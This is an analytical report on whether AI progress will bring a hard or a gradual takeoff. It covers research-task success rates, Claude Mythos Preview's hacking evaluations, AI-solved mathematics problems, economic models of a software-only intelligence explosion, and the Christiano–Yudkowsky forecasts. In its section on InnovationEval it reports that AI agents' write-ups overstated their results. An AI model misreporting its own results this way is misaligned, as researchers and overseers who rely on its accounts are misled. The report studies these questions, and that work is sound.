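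The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support part of this criticism. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates from each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles roughly every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, but the horizon is far shorter. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

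These rough estimates use only two points each, and the 80% figures are far outside the measured range. But they suggest how Naam and METR can both be right. AI has become much better at succeeding sometimes on hard research tasks, but only slightly better at succeeding reliably on short ones. METR's own tests show similar trends at 50% and 80%, so either real work differs from those tests or this extrapolation is misleading.

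### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic described the model's hacking ability as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. Most of these tests measure whether a model can exploit a flaw, for example by using it to run its own code on someone else's computer.

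Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equally good, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because many of the tests had become too easy to show a difference between the models. A seven-month lead is a real jump in the level of ability, but a tiny one by AI Impacts' measure.

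Its effects were larger than that number suggests, probably because attacks require several correct steps in a row. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model showed continued improvement on single challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The other models may still have had some ability, since a model with a 5% chance of success would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time.

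More compute probably explains part of the jump. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos is on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models. In this view, the break came from Anthropic becoming able to train much larger models again, and the extra ability pushed hacking past a dangerous threshold. No public evidence suggests that a new method was responsible, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training to rule one out.

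The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its model, so much of the rise could come from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software and had already been through several AI scanners.

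Later counts have the same problem. *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) includes a chart of flaws that let a stranger break into business systems without a password or a click from anyone inside. Organisations published about 126 a quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. Saxe thinks such charts mostly show that defenders are finding many more bugs.

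### The wave of solved mathematics problems

Mathematics has had a much larger jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 32 of the top 100, including the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

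| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

In total, 95 of the 300 problems were solved in about half a year. At the earlier average of about 3.5 a year, solving that many would have taken 27 years, well past AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

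The count exaggerates how suddenly AI's ability changed, because it combines human and AI results. While AI could solve almost none of these problems, improvements in its mathematics didn't visibly change the total, though they did show up elsewhere. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying in January 2026 that models were still at about the level of a contest problem. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Anyone following these results had some warning, but models went from contest problems to famous open ones in only a few months.

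A threshold is a natural explanation for a sudden rise in solved math problems, since every step of a proof must be right. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and announced results on 372 of them in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If each of the 4,000 problems were like the invented 100-step task, a model with a 5% error rate per step would solve about 24 of them, and halving the error rate to 2.5% would raise that to about 318.

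Extra compute per problem explains little of the wave of solutions. Binder estimates that a typical solution took 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $110, though this average comes from only nine problems. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was an exception, taking about 24,000 times as much. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the October results took a public model about three hours of reasoning each, on average. More training compute may still have helped make the model so reliable.

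Some of the ability also existed before anyone used it. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes an earlier set of ten results that needed only about $2,000 of computing in total. Two older models later proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. This comparison favours the older models, because the people asking already knew AI could solve the problem. But it suggests that part of the jump came from people starting to ask models to solve such problems.

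It is harder to say whether a new method was involved, because OpenAI has released the prompts for only ten of its results and no list of the problems its model failed to solve. Binder found that counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This counts against some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which might have pointed to a special technique. The improvement therefore seems to be in mathematical reasoning generally, perhaps from more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

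If other abilities had improved as much as mathematics, the combined measures should have jumped too. Yet over roughly the same period, METR found that Anthropic's pace had only about doubled. AI research includes steps that can't be checked quickly, such as choosing a promising question, and a few weak steps can hold back a long task.

For example, suppose a research project has 95 technical steps, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and five judgement steps that the AI gets right half the time. It completes the whole project about 3% of the time, and perfect technical skill would barely change that. If its success rate on each judgement step rose to 80%, it would complete the project about 30% of the time. Poor judgement can therefore delay autonomous research for a long time, even as AI's technical skills improve quickly. A moderate improvement in judgement could then suddenly increase the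 amount of research AI can do alone.

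## How much must AI speed up research to cause a hard takeoff without more compute?

In a software-only feedback loop, AI improves AI algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable and let the same chips run more copies of it, and these copies then improve the algorithms further. If the loop is strong enough, it could cause a hard takeoff without any reserve of unused compute.

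At past rates, better algorithms would take roughly 11 to 25 years to make training 100,000 times more efficient. To fit that into one year, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress 11- to 25-fold on average. Economic models differ on whether this is possible, mainly because nobody knows to what extent more and better researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. So far, METR has measured a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic.

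### The feedback loop as an equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with this equation:

A' = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so when A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. A' is the rate at which A rises. K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into total research effort. θ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

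The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort produces only twice as much progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

The feedback loop works through the labour supply, L. Once AI can replace human researchers, L becomes H + A·K_inf/c, where H is the number of humans, K_inf is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute that one AI researcher initially needs. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

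What happens next depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm with a σ of 2 will use about 2% more compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for explosive growth:

| Compute and labour are | σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
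| On the borderline | 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 |
| Complements | below 1 | φ > 1 |

γ is the weight of compute in research effort. With substitutes, effort eventually grows in proportion to A, so A' is proportional to A^(φ+λ). Suppose φ + λ is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. Each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take about 26 months, and after 27 months efficiency would be infinite. If φ + λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 50 years.

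If compute and research labor are complements, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if φ is above 1, so that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

### The ceiling on research effort

A common formula for research effort, with equal weights for compute and labour, is:

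F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when the inputs are complements. Suppose both inputs equal 1 today, and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ is −1, and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
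|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last three rows differ little with ten times the labour but enormously with a million times as much, the level a software-only takeoff would eventually reach.

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software-only explosion would stop before algorithms became even ten times more efficient, if AI research is similar to US manufacturing. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

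How far efficiency would rise depends on the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, λ is 1, and the next doubling of efficiency would otherwise have taken 13 months. With a ceiling of 5.7, efficiency rises 6-fold in the first year if the return is 1 and 16-fold if it is 4, which exceeds Epoch AI's limit of ten. With a ceiling of 32, it rises about 30-fold if the return is 1, 175-fold if it is 2, and 1,900-fold if it is 4.

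Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability among professionals. A 30-fold gain would then add about 1.8 standard deviations, and a 1,900-fold gain about 3.9. Progress within a year could therefore be dangerous even under a firm ceiling that rules out a millionfold gain.

### Does research really have a ceiling?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson answers Epoch AI's objection. He points out that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers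 might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

The manufacturing estimates also cover only the number of workers. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. He considers a ceiling below ten implausible, because excellent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and choose better ideas. These are reasons to doubt the manufacturing figure, but they aren't measurements that could replace it.

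Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments, the two inputs to research, then both grow with A, and the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1 even if they are strong complements.

Better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments on the same compute only if they can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If experiments have to be near the frontier, they will still need as much compute, because better algorithms also improve the largest models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

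Scale-dependent improvements weaken this reply. If the measured rate of progress included gains from using old ideas at larger scale, the discovery of new ideas might have slowed without anyone noticing.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At Greenblatt's estimate of 15-fold annual growth from compute and algorithms together, a 100,000-fold rise would normally take a little over four years. In the calculation above, a ceiling of 32 ruled out a gain that large, even with a return of 4. Davidson's scenario therefore seems to require a ρ closer to zero, or experiments that need less and less compute.

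### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, that suggests compute can replace labour fairly easily.

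In their main model, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. An alternative model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

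Both estimates come from weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the results would not change. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs in the alternative model. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the alternative model's estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

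The level is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu's employee counts also include operations and product staff, and many of their wage figures come from sources such as job postings.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The lower value would make compute and labour complements. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model an explosion is far less plausible when σ is below 1 than when it is above 1. The practical difference is smaller, because with equal weights on compute and labour, a σ of 0.89 would cap the research speedup from extra labour alone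 at about 325 times, leaving plenty of room for a hard takeoff.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at the borderline case, where ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling. They estimated that research compute at a leading company grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and the return to research was just under 1. But a software-only loop increases only labour, which has the other third, so the effective return falls to about 0.3.

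This is well below the level needed for an explosion, although Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough when ρ is 0. The lack of a ceiling is therefore not enough for explosive growth, which also depends on the weight of compute and on whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill propose testing these assumptions by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

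### Models of the whole loop

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covers investment and chips as well as software. According to the review in Astral Codex Ten, it has 16 main parameters, each with a range of possible values. One is the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them, which Davidson puts at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four. He uses a ρ of −0.5, which would give a ceiling of 4 in the equal-weight formula, but in his model the supply of chips also grows.

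An example shows why Davidson expects software to improve very quickly after full automation. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 20,000 researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can replace them, the easy ideas are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company that trained this AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could use a tenth of the same chips to run 100 million AI researchers, who would finish the work in about two weeks. Davidson's rougher estimate is a month.

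The example leaves out compute for experiments and assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in each other's way. With those assumptions relaxed, Davidson's best guess was that AI would take 1 to 12 months to go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a test that uses present-day data and doesn't require a value for ρ. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without more people or chips, when this product is above 1:

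return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grew about threefold a year. Multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, and the paper assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For a hard takeoff without more compute, each point must therefore increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

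Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach it, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

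The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's own tasks rather than the whole research effort. But the threshold is also uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements after pretraining are included. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The benefit per point has probably also risen, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

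Even if AI passes the threshold, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose half of training compute goes to a process that AI can improve easily and half to one it can't. Making the easy half 1,000 times more efficient would only halve the total compute needed. The paper calls these brief accelerations growth spurts. It also considers a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks with checkable answers, including some AI research, while other economically valuable abilities lag behind.

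In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

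AI efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace of research. Capability gains alone let AI take on more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to be spread across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons and task lengths. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required value of 1. Efficiency on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

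Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs span a range of published estimates and come from past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

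Tadepalli deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and measures research effort by staff numbers alone. This probably makes the estimated efficiency return too high, because some past progress came from having more compute for experiments. If research effort grew 3.2-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, the efficiency return would be about 0.8.

### Past progress with fixed compute

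Models of the loop usually multiply algorithmic efficiency by compute, which assumes that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, lists this among its limitations. The assumption matters especially for a software-only loop, because estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing quickly, and the loop would have to work without that growth.

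In its August 2026 essay, Forethought compared algorithmic efficiency gains with and without growth in compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. If that change accounts for a factor of about 60 at this scale, everything else adds only a 2.6-fold gain in eight years, or one doubling about every six years. These figures exclude most improvements in data and everything developers do after pretraining. Patel and Han found gains of 1.57-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months, in experiments at 10^19 FLOP that included better data.

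Progress at small scale can be faster when people work on it directly. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That means it halved about every nine months, although Byrnes attributed part of a similar saving to cheaper hardware.

This table shows how long large gains would take at three of these rates:

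| Gain in efficiency | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 13 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 7 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 100,000-fold | 11 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13 years | 22 years | 30 years |

The number of years is also the average speed-up needed to fit the gain into one year. Ho and colleagues estimated the 8-month rate from years when compute was growing, so it may be too fast for a software-only loop. Research effort would have to increase by more than the speed-up, because ideas get harder to find. If the return to research is 1, cumulative effort has to double for every doubling of efficiency, so a 100,000-fold gain requires 100,000 times as much cumulative effort.

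Scale-dependent improvements seem at first to make a software-only takeoff less likely. If much of past progress depended on growing compute, holding compute fixed would slow future progress, and AI would have to speed up research more to compensate. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where better algorithms help only with enough compute to use them, no amount of AI research could push capability past a certain limit without more compute.

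Forethought points out that the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new improvements possible, researchers may have thoroughly explored the improvements available at 10^18 FLOP but hardly touched those available at 10^27. Past progress at small scale is then weak evidence of how much remains to be found at today's scale. A software-only loop that began after a scale-up to 10^32 FLOP might find many algorithms that would be useless now.

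Forethought offers only analogies for how large this unexplored pool might be. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't. Good organization also probably helps a group of 10,000 people more than a group of ten. These examples make it plausible that large gains at scale remain undiscovered, but they don't show how many there are or how quickly AI could find them.

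Researchers may also have found so many improvements that work best at large scale because they were looking for improvements at that scale. When compute grows every year, developers have little reason to design algorithms for fixed compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI working with fixed compute could focus on getting more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A deliberate effort could then achieve more at fixed compute than past progress suggests.

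Finding improvements that appear only at scale would still take a lot of compute. Anthropic has perhaps 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year for research and training. If it spent all of that on experiments of 10^26 FLOP, it could run about 300 a year, no matter how many AI researchers it had. With experiments of 10^23 FLOP, it could run 300,000. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on whether it can predict large-scale results from small experiments.

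### How well AI does research now

To do the whole job of AI research, an AI must find new ideas and judge whether they work, as well as write code. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of these abilities. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had developed that method in a recent paper that the models had never seen.

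OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. These results are early and based on a single human discovery, and the human researchers may also have tried many ideas before finding one that worked.

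*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but both tests suggest that AI is better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts accept.

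Returns on extra spending on AI agents also diminish quickly. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1% speed-up from human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns fell much more slowly. If newer agents have the same problem, running thousands more of them would add little.

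AI companies report that AI has a larger effect on their own research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The Decoder also reports that the amount of text researchers generate with OpenAI's models more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

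These figures measure activity and don't directly show faster progress. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole project is only about 1.5 times as fast. METR (2026) warns that companies tend to report AI's successes, which makes it hard to compare AI's contribution with that of human researchers.

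METR prefers to look at AI progress itself, but that evidence is available only after a new model exists, and more compute or staff can also accelerate progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up roughly twofold, which these other causes could partly explain. Even if AI caused all of it, the speed-up would be far below the 11- to 25-fold needed for a 100,000-fold gain in a year.

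The gap could close quickly if AI becomes better at choosing what to work on. When Anthropic compared its AI's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for the Claude models of 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

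That small percentage may include the most valuable decisions. If progress depends mainly on rare changes like the switch to the Transformer, AI could automate nearly all of the daily work and still speed up progress only modestly until it can also find the next such change.

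## Which signs would tell a hard takeoff from a gradual one, and which have appeared?

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the world economy was still growing at its usual pace. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that events in this order would favour his view that takeoff will be hard. The proof is only modest evidence for that view, because Christiano had given such an outcome a substantial probability. Signs of a gradual takeoff have appeared too, mainly in AI companies' revenue. Two more direct signs are how much a new method improves frontier models, which outsiders usually can't measure, and the speed of AI research, which Anthropic now expects AI to double.

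### The Riemann hypothesis

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky suggested proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as something AI might do before it had much effect on the economy. A proof would earn little money, so the view that AI advances by becoming steadily more useful doesn't imply when one would come. Christiano gave a one-third chance that AI would prove the hypothesis before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year.

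On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

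The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any acceleration in world output, which is still growing by a little under 3% a year. Calling the proof "automated" is a slight stretch. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

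The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely Yudkowsky had thought the proof was than Christiano had. Yudkowsky put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at roughly 40% if the end was about five years away and 65% if it was further off, which is lower than the 90% or more that Christiano guessed he might give. Christiano's own forecast was one third, so the proof was between 1.2 and 2 times as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast. If we start with a 30% probability of a fast takeoff and treat the two forecasters' views as the only hypotheses, the proof raises that probability to between 34% and 46%.

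Christiano also said the next day that a proof would not be very surprising. He wasn't sure how closely formal mathematics was related to economically useful work, and thought there would be plenty of time for a proof before 7% growth. These views fit poorly with a probability of only one third. Yudkowsky had doubts too, and suspected the hypothesis might be an unusually easy target for AI methods that were still far from general intelligence.

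After the announcement, Yudkowsky said the hypothesis was the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes him, also considers the possibility that the necessary skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if it does, a warning that powerful AI is near is little evidence of whether the remaining progress will be abrupt.

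The result did surprise forecasters. A panel with good track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, of which this is one, would be solved by the end of the year. There was some warning, because OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. But the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the full proof was a "very big leap forward" and seemed at first glance to use completely different ingredients.

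On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. They are still checking it. If it is correct, a human was able to solve the problem without AI by 2026, which makes Claude's proof weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give clearly different probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, before the outcome, that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

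He lost in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. OpenAI's model worked under contest conditions, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Christiano had expected to change his view less if an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Both systems solved five of the six problems but failed the last, which counted as the hardest under his rules. He had put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, and that prediction held up.

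He also listed reasons why the bet revealed little about takeoff. He expected smooth progress in crowded fields, but few people had been working on automated theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* also warned that a specialised system might win gold by brute force if the year's problems needed little creativity. This concern applies less to OpenAI's result, because the company said it had used a general-purpose model.

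The Olympiad gold medals and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are not independent signs, because both reflect the same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning. Someone who had already adjusted for the medals should adjust less for the proof. Doubling the odds of a fast takeoff for each, as if they were independent, would raise a 30% probability too far, to 63%.

### Investment, pay and revenue

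Yudkowsky named several events that would make the world look more like the one Christiano expects, in which takeoff is gradual. One was an investment of more than $50 billion in a single model, and $10 trillion would be a much stronger sign. Another was ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year.

None of these has happened. The final training run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $0.7 billion, at about $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Experiments and staff add a lot to that, but even Anthropic's total compute bill is only about $40 billion a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company raised $65 billion in 2026, which has to pay for several models and for serving customers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American software developers at about $133,000 in 2024, or 1/150 of Yudkowsky's figure.

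Their absence counts only slightly against Christiano, who never expected them this early. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, he said he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, and didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after the main dangers of AI had been faced. But he was more confident than he thought Yudkowsky was that training runs would reach $1 billion, and the largest runs now cost close to that.

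Christiano's list of warning signs for the hard takeoff Yudkowsky predicted described AI that was very capable but had little economic effect. For example, AI might be able to run a factory that builds more factories, yet hardly anyone would use it. Or it might be able to replace programmers completely while investment in improving it stayed small. No AI can run such a factory yet. AI does much of the programming at leading companies, but investment in improving it is already large.

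Revenue fits Christiano's picture better than any of the signs he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, and the company told investors the figure would exceed $50 billion one year later. A gradual takeoff should include a period like this, in which imperfect AI earns large and growing sums, but a hard takeoff could still follow it.

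### Testing a new method

To test whether a new training method could cause a sudden jump, a company would first train models with both the old and the new method at three or more compute budgets, using the same data and tuning both methods equally carefully at each budget. It needs at least three budgets to see whether the curve bends, because a straight line fits any two points.

The company then fits a scaling curve to each method and calculates the compute-equivalent gain. In this invented example, the first three gains are measured and the others are extrapolated:

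| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Gain of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^20 (measured) | 0.8 |
| 10^21 (measured) | 1.3 |
| 10^22 (measured) | 2.0 |
| 10^24 (extrapolated) | 5 |
| 10^27 (extrapolated) | 20 |

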